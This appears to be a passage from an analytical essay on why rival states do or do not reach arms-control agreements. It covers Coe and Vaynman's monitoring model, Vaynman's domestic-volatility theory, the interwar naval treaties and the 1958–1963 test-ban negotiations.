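Leaders can draw the wrong lesson even from a frightening crisis. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), the historian James Cameron writes that failure in Cuba convinced the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that confrontation was no longer useful. If he had succeeded, he might have concluded that nuclear threats worked. Weisiger has the same worry about a nuclear crisis over Ukraine.

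Finally, rivals who want an agreement may not have one ready. Schelling thought that a severe crisis could suddenly make both sides want arms control, but that they would need to have procedures, trained inspectors and equipment prepared in advance.

Rivals may find it easier to cooperate against a danger from somebody else. Cameron shows that by the mid-1960s both superpowers feared the spread of nuclear weapons, especially after China's first test in 1964. They compromised in late 1966, while the United States was at war in Vietnam. The United States dropped its plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding an explicit ban on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. This cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The case supports the view that rivals can agree while backing opposite sides in a war. But Gray could reply that the superpowers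 had restrained everyone except themselves, because the treaty's firm limits applied to other countries and the superpowers promised only to pursue disarmament.

### Predictions for the four worlds

Schelling's argument and Maurer's lead to different predictions.

| World | If shared danger drives agreement | If competition drives agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High tension, coordination succeeds | Likely, if both sides feel the danger | Possible, if each side sees a gain |
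| High tension, coordination fails | Likely only if leaders do not feel the danger or hold out for better terms | Possible, especially if one side is far ahead |
| Low tension, coordination succeeds | Less likely, since there is little to fear | Possible, if each side sees a gain |
| Low tension, coordination fails | Likely, since few people see the need | Possible, if one side prefers its freedom |

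Competitive arms control gives a better reason for keeping two axes than the argument from danger does, because it depends on factors, such as the military balance and each side's forecasts, that need not follow tension. Taken to an extreme that nobody defends, the argument from danger would also justify merging the axes. If high tension always brought agreement and low tension never did, a single axis would describe every possible world.

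The argument that danger leads to agreements is hard to check because an agreement may come after the danger has eased. The Partial Test Ban came ten months after the Cuban crisis, when tension was already lower. The table would therefore list it as a success under lower tension, even if fear brought the two sides together. Like the defenders of Gray's paradox, anyone who makes this argument has to say in advance how long the effect of danger can last.

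A count of treaties also misses unwritten restraint. Schelling noted in 1960 that the superpowers had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement, kept their patrolling bombers behind certain lines and did not jam each other's military communications. Such restraint may be most common when relations are too bad for a treaty. It falls below the threshold for success used here, and either side can end it suddenly, as the Soviet Union did when it resumed testing in 1961.

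Treaties signed in tense years show that rivals can agree when tension is high, but not that tension makes no difference. If rivals reached agreement in 40 per cent of calm years and 10 per cent of tense ones, a list of treaties would still include some from both. To tell whether rivalry and coordination are independent, an author also needs to count the years in which rivals signed nothing.

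## The view that monitoring and domestic politics decide

Two rivals may both want a limit on weapons and still fail to agree on one, because neither can check that the other is keeping to it. How much a state's spies and satellites can see depends little on how hostile the other government is. If the outcome depends on monitoring in most cases, the level of tension between rivals will be a poor predictor of whether they agree to arms control.

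Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the cost of arming. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or 2.2 per cent of its output. States arm to get their way in disputes, so two states could in principle save the money by agreeing to the outcome their weapons would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it. They argue that with good enough monitoring, a state can make a deal even with a rival that wants to overturn the existing order. Trachtenberg denies this.

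States often refuse to let a rival inspect them because the inspectors might learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, an inspection that proves a military base holds no banned weapons may also show the rival how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

### The players and their moves

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. (Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both can arm.) In each of an endless series of short periods, the two states divide disputed issues worth 1 in total.

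1. A either starts a conflict or offers B a share of the disputed issues. "Conflict" covers any costly step A might take against B's weapons, including invasion, sanctions and an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for example by admitting inspectors. It then accepts or rejects A's offer, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend an amount k on trying to arm. The attempt succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success immediately, and A then has to make B better offers.
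4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. The next period begins, and B may try again.

Without a deal, B tries to arm whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. B also keeps inspectors out. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that B does this only to protect itself against what A could do with the inspectors' information in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects.

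### Deals without inspectors

In a closed deal, B promises not to arm, A gives it a larger share in return, and A checks using only its own intelligence. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal. Such a deal is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp)

- δ is the value today of something worth 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
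- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that fails.
- S is the surplus, meaning the total value of the disputed issues over time minus what the two sides would get if the deal collapsed.
- k is the cost to B of one attempt.
- Wn is what the future is worth to B once it is newly armed.
- Vp is what the future is worth to B if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. A can reward B with up to S for keeping the deal. B loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds and becomes public, or if the attempt fails and A notices.

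Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the disputed issues worth 10 over all periods. Let λ be 0.2 and k be 0.1. Conflict is worth 5 to A and 4 to B, so it destroys 1 of the 10. Once armed, B can expect 8. With these numbers, the two sides would end up in conflict without a deal, so S is 1 and Vp is 4.

The temptation to cheat is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4), or 0.62. The expected loss from cheating is 0.18 + 0.72τ, where τ is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, and it reaches 0.62 when τ is about 0.61. If A's chance is 30 per cent, B would cheat and no closed deal is possible. If better satellites raise it to 80 per cent, a deal becomes possible even though the two states are as hostile as before.

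Hostility can still matter because it may change what the two sides would gain from weapons or a conflict. The table shows how changing one value, while the rest stay the same, affects the chance of detection that a deal requires.

| Case | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.61 |
| Being armed is worth 8.5 to B instead of 8 | 0.74 |
| Conflict is worth 5.2 to A instead of 5 | 0.83 |
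| Conflict is worth 4.9 to A instead of 5 | 0.53 |

The rise from 8 to 8.5 might happen if relations worsened and B had more disputes to win by threats. It makes no difference when the detection chance is 0.3, because a deal was already impossible, or when it is 0.8, because a deal is still possible. It changes the outcome only when the detection chance is between 0.61 and 0.74. If the detection chance were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a deal would be possible in 39 per cent of cases between the friendlier pair and 26 per cent between the more hostile one, so hostility would change the outcome in about one case in eight. That share depends on invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, hostility matters most where monitoring is only just good enough or not quite good enough.

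The last two rows show that worse relations can either raise or lower the required chance of detection. If A comes to find conflict more attractive, perhaps because it now wants to overthrow B's government, even a detection chance of 0.8 is too low. If worse relations instead make conflict more damaging, both sides have more to lose and the required chance falls. Jervis found the same ambiguity in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

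### When inspectors learn too much

If A's own intelligence is not good enough to verify B's compliance, B can offer an open deal in which it admits inspectors, allows overflights or hands over data. The monitoring must make cheating likely enough to fail (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that A would rather use the information against B than keep the deal (the security requirement).

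In the example, B could always expel the inspectors and try to arm, which would be worth about 4.69 to it. The deal must therefore give B at least that much, and A at least what it could get from a conflict fought with the inspectors' information. The two sides have 10 to share, so the deal fails if inspections raise the value of conflict to A above about 5.31. Suppose inspections raise the detection chance from 0.3 to 0.8. A deal is still possible if they also shift the value of conflict by 0.2 in A's favour, to 5.2 for A and 3.8 for B, but not if they shift it by 0.4.

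Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In their theory, therefore, only the trade-off stops rivals from limiting their weapons. The trade-off depends on two things that an observer can often assess before negotiations begin.

How hard an arms limit is to monitor depends partly on what it restricts and how strict it is. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, by visiting a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning existing material into bombs is much harder to check, because the work is quick, needs little space and could take place at many military bases. A total ban also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, because a state that hides ten gains far more under the total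 ban.

What inspectors can learn also depends on the state they inspect. They will learn few new secrets if private companies run the factories and a free press reports on the armed forces. But where the army runs the factories and also keeps the government in power, inspectors may learn how to bring that government down.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the most striking case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not provide that proof, because Iraq had previously hidden such programmes too well. Convincing inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Meanwhile the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman,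 drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam's officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the United States took its obstruction of inspections as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war. That goes a little too far, because they also accept the finding of American investigators that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. This plan would have given him a reason to avoid permanent inspections even if the inspectors had all been honest.

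This trade-off also depends on relations between the governments, because hostility did much to create it. Inspections of the palaces were dangerous to Saddam because Washington wanted him dead or out of office. A government that wanted only to limit his weapons could have learned the same secrets without threatening him.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how negotiators can work around the problem. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics saw this as a gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that inspecting the bases might have given the United States a list of targets, and that Iran might have refused any agreement that included such inspections. Another solution is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust the inspector's neutrality,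 however, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave other governments reason to doubt it.

The superpowers understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets, and it recommended limiting inspections. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain why SALT I succeeded after a similar freeze proposal failed in 1964, and why the INF Treaty wasn't possible until inspections could reveal less.

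### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The years between the two world wars are a good test because the same governments tried to limit several kinds of weapon at about the same time. They succeeded with large warships, but talks on land and air forces produced nothing. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the warships' size, guns and total tonnage, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

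Coe and Vaynman explain the difference by how easy it was to count each kind of weapon. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice in good time. The Admiralty, which led the British navy, thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship slightly over the limit, but the Admiralty did not think a small excess mattered much.

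Armies and air forces were harder to count because civilians could join them quickly. A country with conscription had millions of trained men out of uniform. The British noted that France could draft skilled mechanics into its air force from every trade. Factories that made civilian aircraft could also switch to bombers. American officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because no one could tell where the civilian industry ended and the military one began.

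Inspectors could have solved this problem. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and both the British and the French thought this had worked. France insisted on inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused, according to its own records, because inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The Admiralty gave this warning in 1932, and the following year the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

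The British case is especially useful for separating monitoring from tension, because Britain did not want to alarm France, a friendly country, and their good relations did not make inspections more acceptable. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack. If inspections had shown that Britain was too weak to keep this promise, France would have felt less safe and might have looked for security elsewhere.

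The comparison has a weakness, however, because battleships differed from armies and aircraft in more than how easy they were to count. They were so expensive that limiting them saved a lot of money, and France feared a German army much more than a German fleet. Submarines help to separate these explanations, because the Admiralty was as confident of hearing about a new submarine as about a new battleship, yet the Washington treaty did not limit how many submarines a country could build. Good monitoring may have been necessary for a naval treaty, but it was not enough.

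### Naval failures with good monitoring

The Geneva Naval Conference of 1927 is a harder case for the theory. Britain, the United States and Japan met to extend the Washington limits to smaller warships, mainly cruisers. Britain and the United States were on friendly terms, and each could easily count the other's ships. But Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, bigger ones that could cross the Pacific without many bases. The conference broke up in August without a treaty.

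According to Coe and Vaynman, states reach a closed deal whenever their own monitoring is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Monitoring was apparently good enough in 1927, but there was no deal. Their model doesn't account for this because it simplifies bargaining. One side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it, so any deal that would leave both better off goes through. Real negotiators can agree that a treaty would benefit everyone and still fail to conclude one because they disagree about who should benefit most. Weisiger's point that rivals hold out for better terms also applies to friends.

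In 1930 the same three countries agreed in London on limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Counting ships was no easier than before, and relations between the United States and Britain were largely unchanged. The talks succeeded this time because domestic politics had changed. Herbert Hoover had become US president in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald had become British prime minister that June, and both wanted a naval agreement.

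The end of the naval limits also had little to do with monitoring. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a second conference in London. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan, but only in a footnote, and they do not fit this explanation into their model. The obvious way to fit it in is to say, much as Gray would have, that a more ambitious Japanese government put a higher value on a bigger navy and so was more tempted to break free of the limits.

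In the interwar period, then, monitoring better explains which weapons governments limited, while their politics and aims better explain when they agreed and when they stopped. Monitoring alone can explain timing only if monitoring technology changes, as it did when satellites arrived in the 1960s.

Coe and Vaynman support their claim to generality by pointing out that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the settings were important, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement within them. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings rather than drawing them at random.

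### Why political upheaval might help

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a minor role. In their view, hawks in a legislature block treaties because the other side has refused the inspections that would satisfy them, so the trade-off is the underlying cause. Vaynman's book, *Enemies in Agreement*, gives domestic politics a much larger role, but as a source of agreements rather than an obstacle.

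Vaynman's central idea is domestic volatility, which is political change inside a state that makes its future foreign policy harder to predict. Examples include a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle and mass protests. Most political scientists expect uncertainty about a rival to cause conflict. She argues that it also makes arms control more likely, even when nobody knows whether the new leader will be better or worse than the last.

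Suppose a government is estimating the probability that its rival is the kind of state that is strongly tempted to cheat. It is fairly sure of the answer at 10 or 90 per cent and least sure at 50 per cent. Political upheaval in the rival state makes old assessments less reliable, which moves the estimate towards what Vaynman calls the "uncertain middle". The government still leans towards its old opinion, but holds it less firmly.

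What happens next depends on what the two states originally expected of each other. If they expected good behavior, they may have relied on informal restraint without monitoring. When one becomes less predictable, the other wants some protection, so they sign a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Vaynman calls this path hedging. If they expected cheating, they had no agreement. When one becomes less predictable, there is some chance that it would now comply, so the other may risk a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring, a path Vaynman calls risking.

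A simple calculation shows how both paths can exist. Suppose a government gains 20 if it shows restraint and its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 30 under informal restraint, 20 under an agreement with light monitoring and 2 under one with intensive monitoring, because better monitoring lets it respond sooner. Monitoring also reduces the government's payoff, by 1.5 if light and 6 if intensive, mostly because it exposes secrets. A government that shows no restraint gets 0. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

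| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 14.5 | 11.8 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 10 | 10.5 | 9.6 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −10 | −5.5 | 0.8 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −25 | −17.5 | −5.8 | No restraint |

If upheaval moves the estimate from 10 to 20 per cent, the government hedges. If it moves the estimate from 90 to 60 per cent, the government takes a risk on an intrusive treaty. In both cases, the two sides make a formal agreement where they had none before.

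The calculation also shows that when hostile states become more uncertain about a rival, they think better of it. A government that used to put the chance of cheating at 90 per cent and now puts it at 60 has become more optimistic, even if it still thinks cheating is more likely than not. So the risking path departs less than it seems to from the view that arms control follows relations. Supporters of that view could say that beliefs about the rival improved and a treaty followed.

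The hedging path works in the opposite direction, with a formal treaty appearing because one side has become more worried. If both paths are real, formal agreements should be most common between states that are unsure whether they are friends or enemies. Someone who counted agreements in "high tension" and "low tension" years could then find equal numbers and wrongly conclude that relations do not matter. A tension axis would need a middle value to show this pattern.

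Vaynman's theory and the model she built with Coe also treat the rival's intentions differently. In the model, A knows exactly how tempted B is to cheat and is unsure only whether B is cheating now, while in the book A is unsure how tempted B is. The two can be compatible, because a government that thinks its rival is more tempted will demand a higher chance of detection. But then beliefs about the rival help determine how much monitoring is enough.

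### The evidence on volatility

Vaynman tested the theory on her list of about 225 agreements. The statistical tests in her 2014 doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title as the book, cover agreements from 1816 to 2007.

Vaynman tests whether a pair of states was more likely to sign an agreement when one or both had political upheaval at home. The order of the states doesn't matter, so the United States and the Soviet Union count as one pair. Vaynman measures upheaval in two ways, by changes of leader or cabinet and by demonstrations, riots and strikes, using a long-running international data set of domestic political events. A logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the chance of any agreement. Two related models estimate the chances of no agreement, an agreement with little exchange of information, and an agreement with a lot.

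She has to separate the effect of upheaval from the effect of existing relations, because a new leader may also be a friendlier one. She measures how the two states in each pair saw each other beforehand using the policy positions revealed by their votes at the United Nations. She also accounts for military disputes between the two, the balance of power, nuclear weapons, satellites, types of government and earlier agreements.

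With these controls, both leadership change and public unrest make an agreement more likely. The type of agreement also fits the theory, since it depends on how the two states regarded each other before the upheaval. These results are better evidence than a list of successful treaties because they include pairs of states that signed no agreement.

Knowing that the effect is positive does not show a scenario author how large it is, though. Because agreements are rare, volatility could be an important cause of arms control and still be a poor way to predict it. If two rivals normally have a 2 per cent chance of signing an agreement in a given year, an upheaval that doubles the chance still leaves them with no agreement 96 times out of 100.

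UN votes are also an imperfect measure of hostility. They exist only from 1946, so they can't measure relations between earlier rivals. States can also vote alike while preparing to fight each other. India and Pakistan, for example, have often both voted with other developing countries. If votes miss some of the improvement in relations that a new leader brings, the estimated effect of upheaval will wrongly include some of the effect of better relations.

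Counting pairs of states can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. The CFE Treaty had 22 original signatories, which makes 231 pairs, but it came out of a single negotiation.

Vaynman's case studies show the mechanism more directly. In the longest, on the INF Treaty, she argues that each government's doubts about the other's future policy helped them agree. She presents the Lahore Declaration of February 1999 as a hedge. Relations between India and Pakistan had improved modestly during the 1990s, then both countries changed leaders, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. At Lahore they agreed on measures such as advance notice of missile tests. Within a few months they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

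The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel fits the risking path. The two countries had fought a major war in 1973. In 1977 food riots broke out in Egypt, and Israeli voters replaced the party that had governed since independence with Menachem Begin's Likud. Begin had a reputation as a hardliner, which supports Vaynman's claim that a deal can become possible under a new leader who does not look like a reformer. The treaty created closely monitored zones with few or no troops in the Sinai desert.

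Iran's case is more ambiguous. The election of Hassan Rouhani in 2013 preceded the nuclear agreement of 2015. But Iran had also seen unrest in 2009, when huge crowds protested against the official result of a presidential election. That autumn its negotiators provisionally accepted a plan to exchange enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but the government backed out after Iranian politicians attacked the plan. Unrest may make other countries more willing to seek a deal with a government while making that government less able to deliver one.

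Upheaval may also lead to conflict. Research described by Binghamton University found that voters who remove a government do bring real change to foreign policy, but also raise the risk of conflict. This does not contradict Vaynman, because political change could make both agreements and conflicts more likely. Some upheavals would then produce treaties, some crises, and some perhaps both. Tension and coordination would sometimes rise together from a common cause, which would weaken the link between them.

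Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, argues that social protest can help make the protesters' own government want to cooperate. He complains that scholars usually treat domestic politics as a constraint that explains why cooperation fails, or treat the public as merely reacting to its leaders. In Vaynman's theory, by contrast, protests in one country matter because they make its rival less certain. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would have to look at which government softened its position after the protests began.

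### Do leaders choose the monitoring they want?

A sceptic could accept all of this history and still deny that monitoring decides anything. Governments write the inspection rules, so a leader who wants a treaty can accept modest monitoring, while one who does not can demand inspections that the other side is sure to refuse. On this view, an agreement's monitoring terms result from political will, which depends on relations between the states. Vaynman acknowledges a broader version of this view, in which agreements only reflect what powerful states already want to do, but sets that debate aside in her book.

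Coe and Vaynman's own evidence gives the objection some support. They report that Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s came to think that their military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors would have seen much the same things before and after this change of mind, but the leaders minded less afterward. Egel and Vaynman state that the trade-off depends on how much secrecy each side thinks it needs. They add that the early Soviet leadership feared American attack, but also feared that openness to the West would make its own citizens doubt the system.

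This makes the theory hard to test. If a historian calls the trade-off mild whenever the two sides agreed on inspections and severe whenever they did not, the theory will fit every case. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by quoting what officials said in private. That is much better than judging by the outcome, but an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons has an incentive to emphasise the danger that inspections would expose secrets.

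Still, the objection cannot explain everything. Britain's Admiralty was writing for its own cabinet in 1932, and the low stocks it wanted to hide were real. Iraq is even harder to explain this way. Saddam had no banned weapons left to hide and badly wanted an end to sanctions, but he did himself great harm by continuing to obstruct the inspections that might have ended them. His hope of restarting the programmes may partly explain this, but not why the obstruction was concentrated at places connected with his personal safety.

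Leaders also cannot choose what their intelligence services can see. A government that wants a treaty cannot make a mobile missile as visible as a battleship. It can accept a lower chance of detecting cheating, but then it has to defend the treaty against critics at home, and it risks a nasty surprise if the rival cheats.

A fair test would rate how easily each weapon can be counted before negotiations begin. The rating could use the weapon's size, how long it takes to build, how much it resembles civilian equipment and what satellites of the time could detect. If easily counted weapons attract more agreements in both tense and calm years, monitoring has an effect of its own. The sceptic is right if the ratings don't help predict agreements once the state of relations is known. The interwar record roughly supports a separate effect of monitoring, because the powers agreed to limit warships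 but not armies or aircraft. However, Geneva and the lack of limits on submarines show that exceptions should be expected.

Scenario authors have a good reason to keep coordination separate from tension, which is that monitoring depends partly on physics and technology. A government's willingness to admit inspectors is a weaker reason, because its fear of what they might reveal depends partly on what it thinks the other side would do with the information.

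## The Partial Test Ban and SALT, 1962 to 1986

Between 1958 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons through crises in Berlin and Cuba, the Vietnam War and several calmer periods. The table dates periods of tension by wars, crises and threats, not by how the talks were going.

| Negotiation | Tension when talks began | Tension at signature | Tension afterwards |
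|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | High within weeks of the opening in October 1958, when Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin | Lower in August 1963 than at any time since the talks began | Low in Europe, rising over Vietnam from 1965 |
| Freeze proposal | Low in early 1964 | Never signed | |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Mixed in November 1969, with Europe calming and war in Vietnam | Low in Europe and high over Vietnam in May 1972 | Mostly low, with a sharp crisis over the Middle East war of October 1973 |
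| SALT II | Low in November 1972 | Rising in June 1979 | High from December 1979, easing from late 1985 |

### The test ban before the Cuban crisis

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive dust, called fallout, over great distances. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific had almost twice the expected force, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout contributed to a worldwide movement against testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In the autumn of 1958 they stopped testing and opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban on all tests.

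Instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test was much harder to identify because it looks like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones, on which there would be a temporary moratorium. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to their leaders, who were due to meet in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of a deal at the summit disappeared. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. Together they exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and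 1962.

Both setbacks fit the view that arms control follows relations. But the Soviet Union also had a competitive reason to resume testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official record, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said the United States was ahead in weapons development and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage.

### Three inspections or seven

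The two sides argued for years about how many inspections to allow on each other's territory.

| Date | American and British demand per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from late in the year |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Demand dropped | None |

Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. In the autumn of 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean spoke informally and without an interpreter to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he was ready to accept Dean's offer of two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

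By April the difference was down to four inspections a year, but those four greatly affected the chance of catching a cheat. American officials had arrived at a figure of 20 by proposing to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose that five of the 100 are secret tests and that inspectors choose their sites at random. Their chance of visiting at least one of the five is 68 per cent with 20 inspections, 31 per cent with seven and 14 per cent with three.

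Inspectors would do better than this if intelligence told them where to look. The Americans had also overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has, which made monitoring look harder than it was. The work was so secret that they took several years to find the error. If there had been 50 unidentified tremors instead of 100, seven inspections would have had a 55 per cent chance of reaching one of the five tests.

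Khrushchev objected to having any inspectors at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, also concluded that Moscow mainly feared giving away targets. Soviet suspicions had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly for getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. The transparency–security trade-off was severe, partly because of hostility, as in Iraq.

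The two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections and then work out the details, while the Western governments would not fix a number until they knew how inspections would work. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an "impasse" in a joint letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). They suggested a quota covering several years instead of one. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a news agency story in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, put the quota at 30 inspections, or slightly more than four a year, and reported that Khrushchev had hinted he might withdraw even his existing offer.

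He did so on 15 July 1963, when the final talks opened in Moscow. The negotiators immediately turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which needed no inspectors. They already had a text, which the United States and Britain had drafted in August 1962. Within two days they settled the main dispute over it. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and the Soviet side accepted one allowing countries to withdraw. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

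### Did the Cuban crisis cause the treaty?

Many accounts say the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the Partial Test Ban. The JFK Library's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a lesson plan for schools, calls the crisis a turning point because Kennedy and Khrushchev had both faced the possibility of nuclear war. Their letters support this. As the crisis ended in October 1962, both wrote of new efforts on arms control. In December Khrushchev wrote that with Cuba out of the way they could solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests.

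However, Khrushchev's offer that month of two or three inspections only restored what the Soviet Union had offered before late 1961. The crisis also revived efforts to ban all tests, which the two sides pursued for months without success. Khrushchev refused even to consider a limited ban, the kind they eventually signed, until the late spring of 1963.

The treaty's text was ready in August 1962, but Khrushchev had turned down similar proposals since 1959, and there is little reason to think he was about to accept this one. The crisis therefore probably did not delay the treaty by almost a year. It probably made both leaders want an agreement of some kind, but it did not make them agree on what to ban.

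Other circumstances had also changed by July. In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries did the same. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Khrushchev's quarrel with China was also getting worse. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing as a government that refused to stop poisoning the air. Khrushchev received a Chinese delegation at about the same time as Harriman, and its leader, Deng Xiaoping, attacked his policies.

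The third change concerned Germany. Cameron argues that the treaty was part of an unwritten bargain in which West Germany would sign and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The signature reassured Moscow because a country without nuclear weapons would find it much harder to develop them if it could not test in the atmosphere. If he is right, the treaty followed a partial settlement of the political dispute that had caused the worst crises, much as Gray would expect.

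The timing of the treaty favours reduced tension over danger as the explanation. Talks deadlocked in the winter after the Cuban crisis, when fear was fresh, and the agreement came after relations had improved. But this improvement was not independent of arms control, because Kennedy's speech was partly about the test ban. Monitoring explains the content of the treaty much better than either, since the three governments banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out those they needed inspectors to detect. It does not explain the date, because they could have checked a ban on atmospheric tests just as well in 1960.

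### The Senate vote and the tests that continued

Even after the signing, Kennedy doubted that the Senate would approve the treaty. The Cambridge thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963* reports that he told aides approval would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued for testing "in all environments" to keep the country's lead in weapons technology. They accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued and that the United States improved its own means of detecting foreign tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

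In keeping with the condition, American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August, the month Kennedy's envoys signed the treaty. Underground testing became routine, and the arms race went on. The Nuclear Museum quotes the State Department's judgement that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". It also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

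Gray's supporters could reasonably cite the treaty as an agreement that limited little, since it did very little to restrict what the superpowers could build. But it strictly limited where they could test, and the Joint Chiefs, who had wanted atmospheric tests, never got them again. Some Americans even saw the treaty as a way to compete. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the Senate that it could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground.

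Compliance was good but imperfect. According to the National Archives, the treaty forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, but some tests leaked. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that American officials noted Soviet "technical violations", but that a "gentlemen's agreement" kept both governments from criticizing each other in public. France and China never signed, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

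### The failed freeze of 1964

In early 1964, only months after the test ban, the United States proposed to freeze both sides' long-range missiles, medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels. The proposal failed even though relations were better than they had been for years.

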